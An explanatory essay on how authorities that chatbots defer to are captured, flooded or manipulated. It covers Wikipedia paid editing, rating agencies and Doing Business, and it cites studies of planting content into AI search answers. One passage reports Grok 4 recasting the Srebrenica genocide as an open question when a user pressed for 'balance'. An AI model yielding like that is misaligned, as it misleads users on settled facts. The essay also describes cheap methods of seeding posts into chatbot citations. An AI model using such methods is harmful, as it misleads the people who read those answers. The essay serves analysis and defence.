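# How the authorities that AI systems rely on are captured and manipulated

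## What it means for an AI system to defer to an authority

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions about history, medicine, law and politics, and the companies that build them cannot check most of those answers against the evidence. The systems therefore rely on Wikipedia, courts, government agencies, scholarly associations, firms that rate news sites, and whatever pages a web search ranks first. Each of these can serve as a *reference authority*, a body or source whose verdict others accept without checking the evidence themselves. *Deference* means giving a verdict weight because of who issued it. People constantly defer to doctors, encyclopedias and weather services, and they are usually right to. But if a chatbot with a very large audience bases millions of answers on the same few bodies, anyone who can change what those bodies publish can also change the answers,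 which gives people a reason to lobby, infiltrate or deceive them.

### A question that needs a verdict

In July 1995, Bosnian Serb forces killed about 8,000 Bosniak men and boys at Srebrenica. The Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal and the International Court of Justice have ruled that this was genocide, and a UN General Assembly resolution also calls it genocide. Some people still deny the genocide. If a user asks a chatbot for a summary that gives both sides, the chatbot can present the denial as one scholarly position among several, or it can identify that position as denial.

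*Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?* (Kryshtal, 2026) tested nine configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI on questions of this kind. In one conversation, the simulated user asked xAI's Grok 4 to remove the genocide framing from the opening of a summary and treat the matter as an open question. Grok 4 retitled the summary to refer to "events" and moved the legal term to a later section, as one perspective among others. When users pressed for "balance" like this, five of the nine configurations failed in 80 to 100% of conversations, while Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning failed in 7%. The samples are small (fifteen conversations per configuration for this kind of pressure), Claude Sonnet 4 also did the grading, and newer models have since come out. Even so, a polite request was enough to make a model play down rulings that are among the best-documented facts about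 the massacre.

A developer who wants a steadier answer needs some basis for it. Its own staff could rule on Srebrenica, but then they would also have to rule on the Armenians, the Rohingya and many others. They would lack the witnesses and exhumation reports that a court has, and every ruling would invite the charge that a private company was imposing its politics. The developer could instead let the model weigh the matter afresh each time, but the answer may then shift with the user's phrasing. An outside verdict avoids much of this trouble because it is public, rests on a procedure the developer did not design, and requires almost nothing of the developer. But any faults in the body that issued the verdict carry over to the model, including faults that other people have introduced.

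An AI system can also defer to an authority on which questions are settled and which are open to dispute. Anthropic tests its models for political even-handedness, and Kryshtal argues that this standard suits ordinary political disputes but does harm where courts have already assigned responsibility. Someone has to decide which questions belong in each group. An authority that decides this has more power than one that supplies dates and death tolls, because once a question is treated as settled, the system doesn't present the rejected position at all.

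### Written rules, trained habits and web search

A model can come to defer to an authority by three routes, the most visible of which is a written guideline. Anthropic sets out how its models should behave in its constitution, and OpenAI does so in its Model Spec, which *our approach to the model spec* explains. A rule could name an authority, for example "treat the findings of international courts as settled." If it asks only for reliable sources, the choice of authority depends on whatever process decides what counts as reliable. Outsiders can read a published rule and object to it, but lobbyists can also use it to see where to direct their efforts.

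Habit needs no rule. A model learns from an enormous body of text, its *training data*, before anyone uses it, and it comes out with leanings about whom to believe. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, measured those leanings in 13 open-weight models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download. They took fictional people, buildings and organisations and showed each model two tables that disagreed on a single detail, such as a person's nationality. At first the tables carried no source. Then the researchers attributed one table to, say, a government registry and the other to a social media user, and recorded how far the probability of the first table's answer moved:

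source preference = P(answer A, sources named) − P(answer A, no sources named)

Over 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts, the models ranked sources in closely similar orders, with government sources first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the thirteen models put both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. Newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers also ranked higher. The facts were fictional, so the models could not tell which answer was true, and the preferences came from the source labels alone. However, repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse the preference. Extra training cut the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% and kept at least 72.5% of the original preferences, which suggests that developers can fix much of this problem.

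The remaining route is *retrieval*, in which a chatbot searches for pages and uses them to write its answer. Search Engine Journal's *What We Can Learn From Evolving ChatGPT Fan-Out Queries* describes how this works in ChatGPT. The system splits the user's question into several background searches, runs them in parallel, fetches pages and writes an answer that cites only some of them. It may not search if its training data already covers the question. Some background searches look only at a named site, which the article interprets as OpenAI's attempt to keep out spam. If that is right, part of the deferring happens before any page is fetched, in the choice of sites to search.

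AI systems introduce further bias when they write summaries of the pages they find. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Bubbles*, ran 11,000 real search queries through several systems and compared the summaries with the pages they cited. The summaries used more material from Wikipedia, and less from social media, than their shares of the sources would predict. Hedging words such as "perhaps" were 40% rarer in an OpenAI model's answers when it searched the web than when it did not, and rarer still in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results. A model can therefore repeat a slanted source's claims more confidently than it would have answered without searching.

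### How much chatbots cite the leading sources

Wikipedia is near the top of almost every count of the sources in AI answers, but the counts measure different things and their results have changed quickly. In Huang and colleagues' queries, Wikipedia appeared in 49% of the answers from OpenAI's older GPT-4o-mini with search and in 28% of queries on Google's AI Overviews. Those percentages are probably higher than they would be for typical searches, because Google built that set of queries from searches in which a Wikipedia page ranked near the top.

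Infobae's *Un análisis revela que ChatGPT cita cada vez menos a Reddit* (2026) reports a more recent analysis of millions of US ChatGPT answers by the search-marketing firm Ahrefs. It found that ChatGPT cited Wikipedia in one answer in seven in March 2026 and in one in 35 by late September. Reddit's rate fell from one in five to one in 43. PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical research, rose from 64th to fourth among the sites ChatGPT cited most, and the US Food and Drug Administration entered at eighth. Among the top 200 sites, the share of citations going to publishers with OpenAI licensing deals rose from 7.5% to 12.5%.

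Wikipedia overtook Reddit because Reddit fell further, and it now ranks first. *The 50 Most-Cited Websites in ChatGPT (November 2026)* (Ong, 2025), which Ahrefs updates every month, gives Wikipedia 10.1% of the citations that go to the top 50 sites. Its share of all citations is smaller. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) put it at 3.2% for ChatGPT in March, which was still the largest share in that study's much smaller set of questions. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that, of the citations going to the 25 sites that AI search engines cite most, 15.2% went to Wikipedia and 33.0% to government websites combined.

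Other chatbots favor different sources. Meltwater's *AI search visibility report* (2026), based on 88.6 million citations from October, lists Wikipedia as the leading source for Claude and Microsoft's Copilot, the US National Institutes of Health for ChatGPT, YouTube for AI Overviews, Yahoo for Perplexity and X for Grok. X and Grok have the same owner, and Wenxin, the chatbot of the Chinese search company Baidu, also often cites its owner's sites. Liu and colleagues found that 24.4% of Wenxin's citations were to Baidu's own sites, nearly fourteen times the rate for other chatbots.

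Ahrefs, Meltwater and their competitors sell tools for tracking such citations, and their samples differ widely. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Links Out Most On Travel Questions* reports an estimate by the analytics firm Similarweb that only 6.8% of all ChatGPT answers on US desktops included a citation in May 2026, up from about 1.3% in June 2025. A sample from two months earlier, in which Reddit alone appeared in a fifth of answers, must have drawn on a different mix of questions. Southern's (2026) *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows* adds that most answers to logged-out free users involved no search. An answer from training data can depend just as much on Wikipedia without citing it, so citation counts measure only one of the three routes of deference.

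### Ways to bend an authority

*Capture* is lasting control or decisive influence over how an authority reaches its verdicts. A group of nationalist administrators had such control over the Croatian-language Wikipedia for years. *Manipulation* is getting false or slanted content into an authority's output without controlling the authority. The firm Wiki-PR did this for paying clients with *sockpuppets*, accounts that pose as independent people but are run by one person or firm. *Outside pressure* means threats or inducements that push an authority to change a verdict it still formally controls, as when a government threatens to cut an institute's funding unless it removes a finding.

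*Flooding* differs from these because the attacker does not have to interfere with the authority itself. Instead, the attacker publishes so much material that automated systems find it alongside the real authorities or in place of them. The Pravda network does this with websites that republish pro-Russian material in bulk. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, coined the term *LLM grooming* for seeding the web with content meant for language models to absorb. Flooding works best in a *data void*, a subject on which searches find little reliable material, so poor sources rank at the top. It can also exploit the repetition effect that Schuster and colleagues found, in which a model may accept a claim that has been repeated many times even when a better source contradicts it.

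Checking where a page comes from will catch some floods and some sockpuppets, but it will not detect capture, because a captured authority's output really does come from that authority.

### The argument in steps

The case that reliance by AI endangers the bodies it relies on runs as follows.

1. On some questions an AI system must give weight to an outside body's verdict, because neither the system nor its developer can check the evidence each time.
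2. When many people use the system, a change in that verdict, or in what appears under the body's name, changes what many people read.
3. Some firms, governments and movements gain from such a change.
4. They will attempt it when the expected gain exceeds the cost.
5. For at least some authorities, reliance by AI raises the gain faster than the authority's defences raise the cost.
6. Those authorities will therefore face more attempts than they would have faced without AI, and some attempts will get through to the answers.

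Premise 2 can fail. A user persuaded Grok 4 not to defer to either of two courts, and corrupting an authority that a model ignores does nothing to influence the model. The argument depends most on premise 5, which will hold for some bodies and not others. Bending an international court is slow and expensive, while anyone can edit a wiki, though other editors may undo the change within minutes. The argument is also no reason to think a developer would do better by settling every question itself, since lobbyists would then only need to influence that one company.

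### When an attack pays

Premises 3 to 5 fit into one inequality. An attack pays when

(chance it survives) × (people reached) × (value per person) > cost

The value may be money, or whatever a government would pay to shift one reader's view. The table gives invented numbers for a slanted passage in an encyclopedia article that 100,000 people read directly, before and after chatbots relay it to 900,000 more.

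| Situation | Chance it survives | People reached | Value per person | Expected gain | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No chatbots | 10% | 100,000 | $0.05 | $500 | $2,000 |
| Chatbots repeat the passage | 10% | 1,000,000 | $0.05 | $5,000 | $2,000 |
| Same, with a little more defence | 5% | 1,000,000 | $0.05 | $2,500 | $2,000 |
| Same, with a much larger defence budget | 3% | 1,000,000 | $0.05 | $1,500 | $4,000 |

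The encyclopedia is the same in the first two rows, but an attack that loses money in the first returns two and a half times its cost in the second. Halving the chance that a slanted passage survives does not make the attack unprofitable again. The larger review budget does, because extra reviewers catch more slanted passages and force the attacker to spend more on disguise. However, the encyclopedia pays for those reviewers, while the chatbot companies benefit from its work.

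The second row assumes that every chatbot answer carries the passage, which greatly overstates the attacker's likely reach. With these numbers the attack breaks even at 400,000 people, so the passage has to appear in one chatbot answer in three. Liu and colleagues measured a similar rate. They published posts containing distinctive phrases on sites that chatbots often cite, then looked for the phrases in the answers. Eight of ten chatbots cited their posts on a made-up concept within a week, and from the first citation onwards 32.2% of answers on that subject contained one of the phrases. On a matter of opinion that had already been discussed at length, the figure was 3.5%. These were ordinary public posts, and a passage in Wikipedia might appear in more answers. Still, the gap suggests that planted posts can easily get into answers about an obscure company or a little-reported war, but not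 into answers about a subject like Srebrenica, which thousands of pages already cover.

An attack can cost much less than $2,000. Liu and colleagues paid a marketing vendor $14 for posts on an invented research topic. The vendor put 13 posts on five platforms, and one chatbot cited them within an hour. With the table's invented figures of 10% and five cents, a $14 attack needs to reach only 2,800 people to break even. The researchers treat the purchase as a single case and do not claim that anyone can reliably steer arbitrary answers.

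The inequality leaves out two things that could matter. First, some chatbot users would otherwise have read the encyclopedia itself, so AI adds fewer readers than assumed in the table. Second, attackers have rivals. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (Hu, 2025) models two competing sellers who repeatedly decide whether to manipulate an AI search engine's ranking. If both succeed at once, the answers get worse, users leave and both sellers lose business. When attacks nearly always work, this prospect helps deter them. A defence that lowers the success rate from high to moderate weakens the deterrent, because each seller still has a fair chance of success but both are less likely to succeed at once. Under some conditions, a partial defence therefore leads to more attacks than no defence. This result concerns commercial rivals and may have little bearing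 on a government with no competitors trying to manipulate the same answers.

### Three claims and the evidence they need

Three claims need separate evidence: that people manipulate Wikipedia, that AI has made this worse, and that chatbots now repeat the lies.

To show that authorities attract manipulation, it is enough to find attempts documented in court findings, account bans, leaked instructions or admissions. Cases from before chatbots are the most useful because AI cannot have caused them. The record over-represents people who got caught, so it can establish that manipulation happens but is little help in estimating how often.

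It is harder to establish that AI systems' reliance on a source attracts more manipulation of it. A rise in attempts since chatbots became popular could have another cause, such as the falling price of machine-written text. There is some supporting evidence of motive. *Wikipedia Now Accounts for Nearly Half of ChatGPT's Top Citations* (2026), by the public relations firm 5W, tells companies that a Wikipedia presence is "a prerequisite for AI visibility", and Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026) describes communications staff redirecting their efforts as chatbots' sources change. But much of this demand for influence is legitimate; 5W advises companies against editing their own pages and recommends seeking press coverage. A comparison over time would be stronger evidence. During 2026, ChatGPT's citations moved sharply away from Wikipedia and Reddit and towards medical databases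 and regulators. If reliance attracts manipulation, attempts to influence ChatGPT should have shifted towards those sources too.

To show that manipulation changes what AI systems say, a researcher has to trace specific content from where it was planted to an answer. Liu and colleagues' method is a good model for retrieval. It involves planting a phrase that appears nowhere else, after confirming that no chatbot already produces it, and counting how often it turns up afterwards. A citation alone is weak evidence, because an answer may cite a page to rebut it or may take nothing from it. Training data leaves no citation, so a researcher has to train one model with the planted material and another without it, then compare their answers.

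## Credit ratings and the World Bank's business ranking

Outside AI, many people deferred to credit ratings and the World Bank's business ranking, and both turned out to be badly distorted. Credit rating agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay, and US regulators wrote those grades into binding rules. The World Bank, a lender owned by its member governments, ranked countries by how easy they made it to run a business, and governments and investors followed the ranking mostly out of habit. It is harder to establish whether this reliance caused the distortion.

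### How ratings entered the rules

A credit rating is a letter grade for a bond, with AAA ("triple-A") at the top. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch issue most of them. US bank examiners had used ratings since the 1930s, but the practice spread after 1975, when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, changed its capital rule for brokers. The rule requires brokers to keep a minimum amount of capital, and it counts their bonds at a discount to allow for losses. The change allowed a smaller discount on bonds with good grades from at least two "nationally recognized" agencies, and the SEC decided which agencies qualified. Over the following decades, regulators wrote similar rules for money market funds, insurers and banks. A grade could then determine which bonds a firm was free to buy and how much capital it had to hold, regardless of the firm's own view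 of the bond.

In the early 1970s, the agencies also began charging bond issuers for ratings instead of selling the ratings to investors by subscription. An issuer can show a planned bond to several agencies, learn roughly what grade each would give, and hire the most generous. This shopping around inflates grades even if every agency is honest. If three agencies make unbiased estimates and the issuer publishes only the most favourable, the published grade will on average be too high. Estimates differ most for complicated bonds, so issuers gain most from shopping around when they sell those.

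### Triple-A mortgage securities

In the 2000s the most complicated bonds were made from home loans. Banks pooled thousands of mortgages and sold claims on the repayments in layers, called tranches. Losses fall on the bottom tranche first, so holders of the top one lose nothing until the tranches below have lost everything. The lower tranches were hard to sell, so banks pooled those too and divided the new pool into tranches. This was called a *collateralized debt obligation*, or CDO, and the rating agencies gave a large part of a typical CDO their top grade.

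Whether the top slice of a CDO deserved its grade depended on how likely the mortgages were to fail together. In an invented example, a CDO holds ten lower tranches of mortgage securities, each with a 10% chance of default, and its top slice loses money only if five or more default. If the tranches default independently, the chance of a loss is about 0.16%. If they always default together, because of a national fall in house prices, the chance is 10%.

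Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage securities and $736 billion of CDOs between 2000 and 2007, according to *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, a staff report for the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official US inquiry. The Commission later reported that Moody's gave a triple-A to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities in those years and, after house prices fell nationally, eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a Senate investigation, reports that S&P downgraded or put on watch more than 6,300 mortgage securities and 1,900 CDOs on a single day in January 2008. Because many firms relied on the same ratings, the downgrades affected them all at once, triggering sales of assets that had lost their investment-grade status and pushing prices down further.

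The *Testimony of Nicolas Weill* (2010) gave the commission Moody's own account. Weill, who ran the firm's monitoring of US mortgage securities in 2007, said Moody's had believed early that year that the securities it rated had enough protection against losses. That may well be true, but an agency can sincerely believe in a model that it would have questioned sooner if its clients had disliked the results.

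### The regulatory licence and its rival

Years before the crash, the law professor Frank Partnoy argued in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (1999) that once a rule gives privileges to holders of highly rated bonds, an issuer gains from a high grade even if the grade gives investors no information. The agency is then selling access to those privileges, which Partnoy calls a *regulatory licence*, and only agencies that the regulator recognises can sell it. An agency with a record of bad grades would normally lose customers, but issuers need the licence and have few other places to get it, so fear for its reputation does much less to keep an agency careful.

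The simpler, rival explanation is that banks paid for ratings, wanted high ones and got them. In a statement on its findings, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations said the agencies had let Wall Street affect their analysis "for the money". The three largest agencies' combined annual revenue rose from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, mostly from rating complex products. Demos, a US think tank that also blames the business model, notes that Moody's had the highest profit margins in the S&P 500 in five of the years between 2000 and 2007.

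Neither explanation alone accounts for the timing. The rules and the issuer's fee both dated from the 1970s, and ordinary corporate bond ratings, which had the same rules and fees, held up far better in the crisis. Mortgage securities differed because the issuer could redesign them. A bank could swap loans in and out of a pool until the agency's model produced the desired grade, whereas a carmaker cannot replace its factories in the week before a rating. A few banks also brought much of the business, so losing one client was expensive. The fee and the flexible product explain how issuers got inflated grades, and the licence helps explain why buyers accepted them, since many needed the grade, accurate or not. In the earlier cost-and-benefit model, the rules raised the value of a false verdict, and issuer payment made one easier to get.

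### What happened when Congress removed the ratings

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 did more to reduce regulators' reliance on credit ratings than to change how rating agencies are paid. It ordered federal agencies to find the references to credit ratings in their rules, remove them and substitute other standards of creditworthiness. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that the Act did little about the conflict of interest that arises when issuers pay for ratings. If regulators' reliance on ratings had caused most of the damage, removing it should have weakened the rating agencies considerably.

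It does not seem to have done so. Partnoy (2017) concludes in *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?* that the reforms failed, that regulators thwarted Congress's intent and that the major agencies remained hugely profitable. Claire Hill, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, calls the Act's rating reforms "not bad" but "not particularly good", because they do too little to address the main causes of inflated ratings.

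Regulators had come to depend on the rating agencies so heavily that they could not easily penalise them. The Act exposed the agencies to greater legal liability when an issuer quoted their ratings in its offering documents, so the agencies refused permission to quote them. But SEC rules required issuers of many asset-backed bonds to disclose the ratings, and without permission those issuers could not sell their bonds. The SEC waived the requirement the day after the president signed the Act, and later extended the waiver indefinitely.

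Regulators also had to find a substitute for ratings. Money market funds compete on the interest they pay, so a fund that judges for itself which bonds are safe has a reason to judge generously. Private investors had also written ratings into their own contracts and investment mandates, which the Act did not change. Partnoy's evidence could therefore mean that regulators never properly removed the licence, that investors' habits kept ratings valuable without it, or both. If investors' habits did keep ratings valuable, repealing a rule that defers to an authority ends only some of the reliance on it.

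### How countries competed on Doing Business

The World Bank's *Doing Business* report measured aspects of business regulation, such as the number of days needed to register a company. By 2019 it ranked 190 economies on 41 indicators. Its designers wanted governments to compete. In a 2005 staff paper, Simeon Djankov, one of the report's founders, and his co-authors defended using a single rank: "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win."

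Many governments wanted to climb the World Bank's Doing Business ranking. In 2012 Vladimir Putin ordered Russia's government to raise the country from 120th place to 50th by 2015 and 20th by 2018. India and Morocco aimed for the top 50, and Indonesia for 40th place. *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*, by the Bank's own Independent Evaluation Group, found that the indicators informed about 64% of the Bank's country strategies between 2010 and 2020. Institutions occasionally relied on the ranking formally, as when a US aid agency used some of the indicators in awarding funds, but most governments and investors were free to ignore it.

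In *The Power of Ranking*, Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019) tested whether investors ignored the Doing Business ranking. They asked 150 US investment professionals how likely they would be to recommend investing in an unnamed emerging economy, on a scale from 1 to 7. Everyone saw the same figures for growth, inflation, unemployment and income. Some also read that the country ranked 30th on Doing Business, others that it ranked 130th, and a control group saw no rank. The group shown 30th place scored the country 1.13 points higher than the group shown 130th. Compared with the control group, a rank of 130th lowered the score by almost a point, while a rank of 30th made no significant difference. This gives governments a strong reason to avoid a fall in the ranking. The experiment measured stated intentions under artificial conditions, so it doesn't show how much the ranking affected actual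 investment.

More than 50 countries set up committees that used the World Bank's business indicators to plan reforms. Between 2007 and 2014, these countries rose by an average of 11 places in the ranking, while the others fell by 13. They gained about 1.03 places for each reform, compared with 0.55 for the others. Doshi and colleagues infer that the committees chose reforms strategically, but take no position on whether the reforms were good.

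### How China stayed in 78th place

In 2021 the law firm WilmerHale gave the Bank's board a report, for which its lawyers had reviewed 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees. The report, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), reconstructs the changes almost day by day.

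China had ranked 78th in the 2017 edition, and its officials had complained for months that the ranking didn't reflect their reforms. The Bank needed China's support for a capital increase it was then negotiating. In October 2017 the final draft of the 2018 edition ranked China 85th, because countries near it in the table had improved faster. A member of the report's leadership approved the draft for printing on October 16. The next day, aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked the team to simulate China's score with Hong Kong's data included, which would have lifted it to 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, took over on October 18 and ruled out that option for political reasons. Another idea was to score China on the better of Beijing and Shanghai instead of averaging the two cities, but the same change would have raised other countries too.

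According to Machen and colleagues, Djankov, by then an adviser to Georgieva, worked with the team's leaders to find data that they could change with some justification and little effect on other countries. They changed three items, which covered starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes. One concerned a Chinese law on secured lending, which suited them because experts disagreed about it and no other country had the same law. China returned to 78th, its rank the year before, so readers outside the Bank saw no sudden jump that might have made them suspicious.

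Two years later, a draft list of the countries that had improved most put Jordan first and Saudi Arabia second. The investigators found that Djankov told the team to find a way to move Jordan out of first place. A team member went to Jordan to check its reforms and reported that the data were correct, so the team raised Saudi Arabia's score instead. Saudi Arabia bought a lot of advice from the Bank, and Djankov had predicted in a speech there that the advice would improve its results. One of the changes also affected the United Arab Emirates, which had a similar tax. Djankov also suspected Azerbaijan's government of influencing the local contributors who supplied the data, and had the team withhold credit for three reforms that the team had judged genuine.

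The Bank published corrections in December 2020. Scroll.in's *Ease of doing business* gives the ranks before and after:

| Country | Edition | Published rank | Corrected rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | 2018 | 78 | 85 |
| Saudi Arabia | 2020 | 62 | 63 |
| United Arab Emirates | 2020 | 16 | 16 |
| Azerbaijan | 2020 | 34 | 28 |

Saudi Arabia's overall rank barely moved, but it lost first place on the list of improvers, which was the more newsworthy result.

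The World Bank's *Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (2020), an internal audit, asked 15 team members about pressure. Nine said they had felt direct or indirect pressure to manipulate data, and eight of the nine said they had done so. They did not report this until June 2020 because they feared retaliation. A review by colleagues across the Bank offered little protection, because staff could change the data afterwards without documented approval from senior management.

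### Replies, and the end of the series

Georgieva, who led the International Monetary Fund (IMF) when the findings came out, rejected them. She told IMF staff that she had only asked the team to "double-check, triple-check" China's data, according to *The World Bank's Deregulation Guide Goes Down in Flames*. In October 2021 the IMF's board said its review had not conclusively shown that she played an improper role, and it kept her in the post. Kim told the investigators that his aides might have mistaken his wish to know China's rank for an instruction to improve it, and the investigators found no proof that he had directly ordered a change. Djankov denied any role in revising the 2018 edition, but the investigators did not find his denial credible. He defended his treatment of Azerbaijan as correct. China's foreign ministry called for a comprehensive investigation, according to MarketBeat's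 *World Bank cancels business report after investigation* (2021). Machen and colleagues did not accuse Chinese or other government officials of misconduct.

The Bank had earlier warnings. In 2013 it rejected an independent panel's advice to drop the ranking, as Devex's *Data concerns reopen debate over World Bank Doing Business rankings* recalls. Its chief economist, Paul Romer, resigned in 2018 after questioning changes to Chile's position. When it announced the corrections, the World Bank (2020) still planned to publish another edition. Nine months later, the World Bank (2021) ended the series in a statement that began by calling trust in its research "vital". It released the investigators' report the same day.

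### Campbell's and Goodhart's laws

Writers on rankings often cite two "laws" from the 1970s. The American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the processes it is meant to monitor. The British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, proposed that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." The popular version of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is a later paraphrase.

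Doing Business fits both halves of Campbell's law, because officials corrupted the indicator and governments shaped their reforms to suit it. The Independent Evaluation Group describes a country that had thoroughly streamlined its construction permits but where businesses still had to meet an official who expected a bribe. The evaluators later advised against using such indicators as explicit targets for reform. Azerbaijan's case fits the law less well, because the investigators attribute the country's lower score to Djankov's own distrust of its government rather than to outside demand for a particular result.

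Goodhart's law applies only where a regularity held before anyone exploited it. Corporate ratings met that condition, since higher-rated companies had defaulted less often for decades. Banks exploited investors' trust in that record when they designed mortgage securities to earn the same ratings, but the new securities had only a short record of their own, so part of the failure was forecasting error. The Doing Business ranking may have had little such regularity to begin with. An earlier comparison with surveys of firms, which Doshi and colleagues cite, found that the formal rules behind the ranking were largely unrelated to what businesses experienced. The Doing Business team altered China's data directly, which is not an example of Goodhart's law.

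### What carries over to AI

These cases support the claim that authorities attract manipulation, and they show how parties that want a favorable verdict can have an easy way to change it. They do not show that reliance on an authority is enough to attract manipulation, because in both cases the assessed parties also had money that the authority or its parent needed, whether rating fees, advisory contracts or a contribution to the Bank's capital. Comparing Doing Business with its less popular rivals would better test the effect of reliance. Doshi and colleagues counted seven similar indexes, which together received about a third of the media mentions. If those indexes faced less pressure despite similar funding, reliance would be the more likely cause. A developer choosing which bodies an AI system should trust would benefit from checking who pays for a body's other activities as well as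 for its verdicts.

A chatbot that gave China's rank as 78th would have quoted the official source correctly for more than three years after the 2018 edition came out. A model that learned the figure from old web pages might still repeat it after the correction.

The analogy is weakest on incentives. A bank could learn from published rules how much a triple-A rating would be worth to a buyer, and a single step up in grade could decide whether a fund was allowed to own the bond. Someone trying to influence a chatbot usually cannot see how much weight the model gives a source, and the next version may weigh it differently. A model can also compare a source with others, while a regulated firm had to follow the grade even when its own analysts disagreed. This uncertainty should make expensive campaigns less attractive, but it will do little to deter attempts that cost almost nothing.

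A published guideline that named an authority as decisive would make AI's reliance on that authority much more like the reliance on credit ratings that regulators wrote into their rules. Deleting the guideline later might not undo the effect if training had already taught the model to prefer that source, just as investors kept using ratings after Congress told regulators to stop relying on them.

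## Paid editing of Wikipedia: Wiki-PR and Portland Communications

Moody's and the World Bank needed money from the parties they assessed, but Wikipedia charges nothing for an article. Volunteers write the text, and the Wikimedia Foundation, a US nonprofit, runs the servers and raises donations. A company that dislikes its article has nobody inside the institution to pay, but it can pay an outsider to pose as a volunteer. Firms have sold this service since at least 2006. Volunteers and journalists have exposed two of them in detail, Wiki-PR in Texas and Portland Communications in London.

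### How volunteers check an edit

Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, and the changes are published immediately. The software keeps every earlier version. A "view history" button lists them with the time of each edit, the account that made it and a comparison of the text before and after. Any other editor can revert the change, restoring the earlier version.

Almost all checking therefore happens after publication. Editors keep watchlists of articles they care about, patrollers read feeds of recent edits and new pages, and automated programs undo obvious vandalism, often within minutes. Editors discuss disagreements on the article's talk page. New material needs a published source if anyone is likely to challenge it. If independent publications have hardly covered a subject, it fails Wikipedia's test of *notability*, and editors can delete its article after a public discussion. This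 protection is uneven, because thousands of people may watch the article on a president while almost nobody watches the one on a mid-sized charity.

Wikipedia's rules allow some paid editing. In 2013 the site's terms of use warned against "misrepresenting your affiliation with any individual or entity", as quoted in TechCentral.ie's *Wikimedia asks editing firm to stop changes to Wikipedia*. A separate policy banned deceptive use of several accounts. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, wanted a stricter "bright line" rule under which paid advocates could suggest changes to other editors but never edit an article themselves.

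### How an article on an encryption firm exposed a network

Owens's *The battle to destroy Wikipedia's biggest sockpuppet army* describes an August 2012 discussion on whether to delete the article on CyberSafe, an English encryption company. Every fact in the article had a citation to a news outlet, but a volunteer with the username DocTree checked the links and found that the stories were about internet security in general and barely touched on CyberSafe. Several accounts then defended the article with nearly identical arguments. These accounts had edited either nothing else or only articles on similar small companies.

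DocTree reported five accounts as suspected sockpuppets. A small group of vetted volunteers can investigate such reports with a tool called CheckUser, which shows an account's IP address (the number that identifies its network connection) and details such as its browser and operating system. Two accounts that share an address may belong to two people in the same office, but if the browser, operating system and software versions also match, the accounts more likely belong to one person at one computer. The investigators grade each result, from "confirmed" through "technically indistinguishable" and "likely" to "inconclusive".

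The five accounts were sockpuppets, and the data suggested there were more. Volunteers went through the articles these had edited, listed other accounts with the same habits and submitted that list for another technical check. An especially revealing habit was that several accounts would work on an article at the same time without ever disagreeing or using its talk page, which is rare among genuine editors.

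CheckUser is weak against freelancers who edit from home on a client's instructions, because each has a separate IP address and computer. Wikipedians call such recruits "meatpuppets". *Wiki-PR's extensive network of clandestine paid advocacy exposed* (The ed17, 2013), an article in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, the Signpost, reports that Wiki-PR hired remote workers through online job sites and frequently changed IP addresses. Its writers avoided the patrollers by drafting an article in a user's personal area and then moving it into the encyclopedia, so that it never appeared in the feed of new pages, a gap someone had reported in 2007.

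Much of the investigation fell to a few volunteers. By September 2013, more than 50 editors had made over 900 edits to the page that recorded it. One administrator, Dennis Brown, spent twelve hours in one day verifying, tagging and blocking 199 accounts, and thought he was perhaps a quarter of the way through. Brown and the other volunteers were unpaid, while an anonymous reviewer on a jobs site said Wiki-PR paid $9 an hour.

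### What Wiki-PR sold

Jordan French and Darius Fisher founded Wiki-PR in 2010. The company claimed 12,000 clients and a staff of 45 "Wikipedia editors and admins". Admins are volunteers who can delete pages and block accounts, so the claim to employ some alarmed Wikipedians, though nobody has shown that it was true. Wiki-PR wrote and translated articles, watched them for unwelcome changes, and offered "crisis editing" for clients in trouble. It found customers by sending thousands of unsolicited emails. In one, it told the recipient that competitors were already getting onto Wikipedia.

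The ed17 reports that an article cost around $500 in 2011 and $2,000 or more by 2013, depending on the client's size, plus $99 a month for monitoring. Four former clients told Owens they had paid $500 to $1,000 and then $50 a month. Both accounts could be accurate if those clients were small or had signed up early. An earlier firm, MyWikiBiz, offered articles for $49 to $99 in 2006.

Wiki-PR could arrange press coverage for clients that had too little to pass the notability test. One client said that before creating its Wikipedia page, the company had arranged seven articles about the client, based on written interview questions. Many of the network's citations led to websites that accept contributions from anyone. In at least one article, links to the reader-written sections of CNN and Yahoo were labeled to look like the outlets' own reporting. A volunteer who checked only whether a cited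 source existed would have found that it did. However, the same few websites kept appearing in the firm's articles, which helped investigators find more of those articles.

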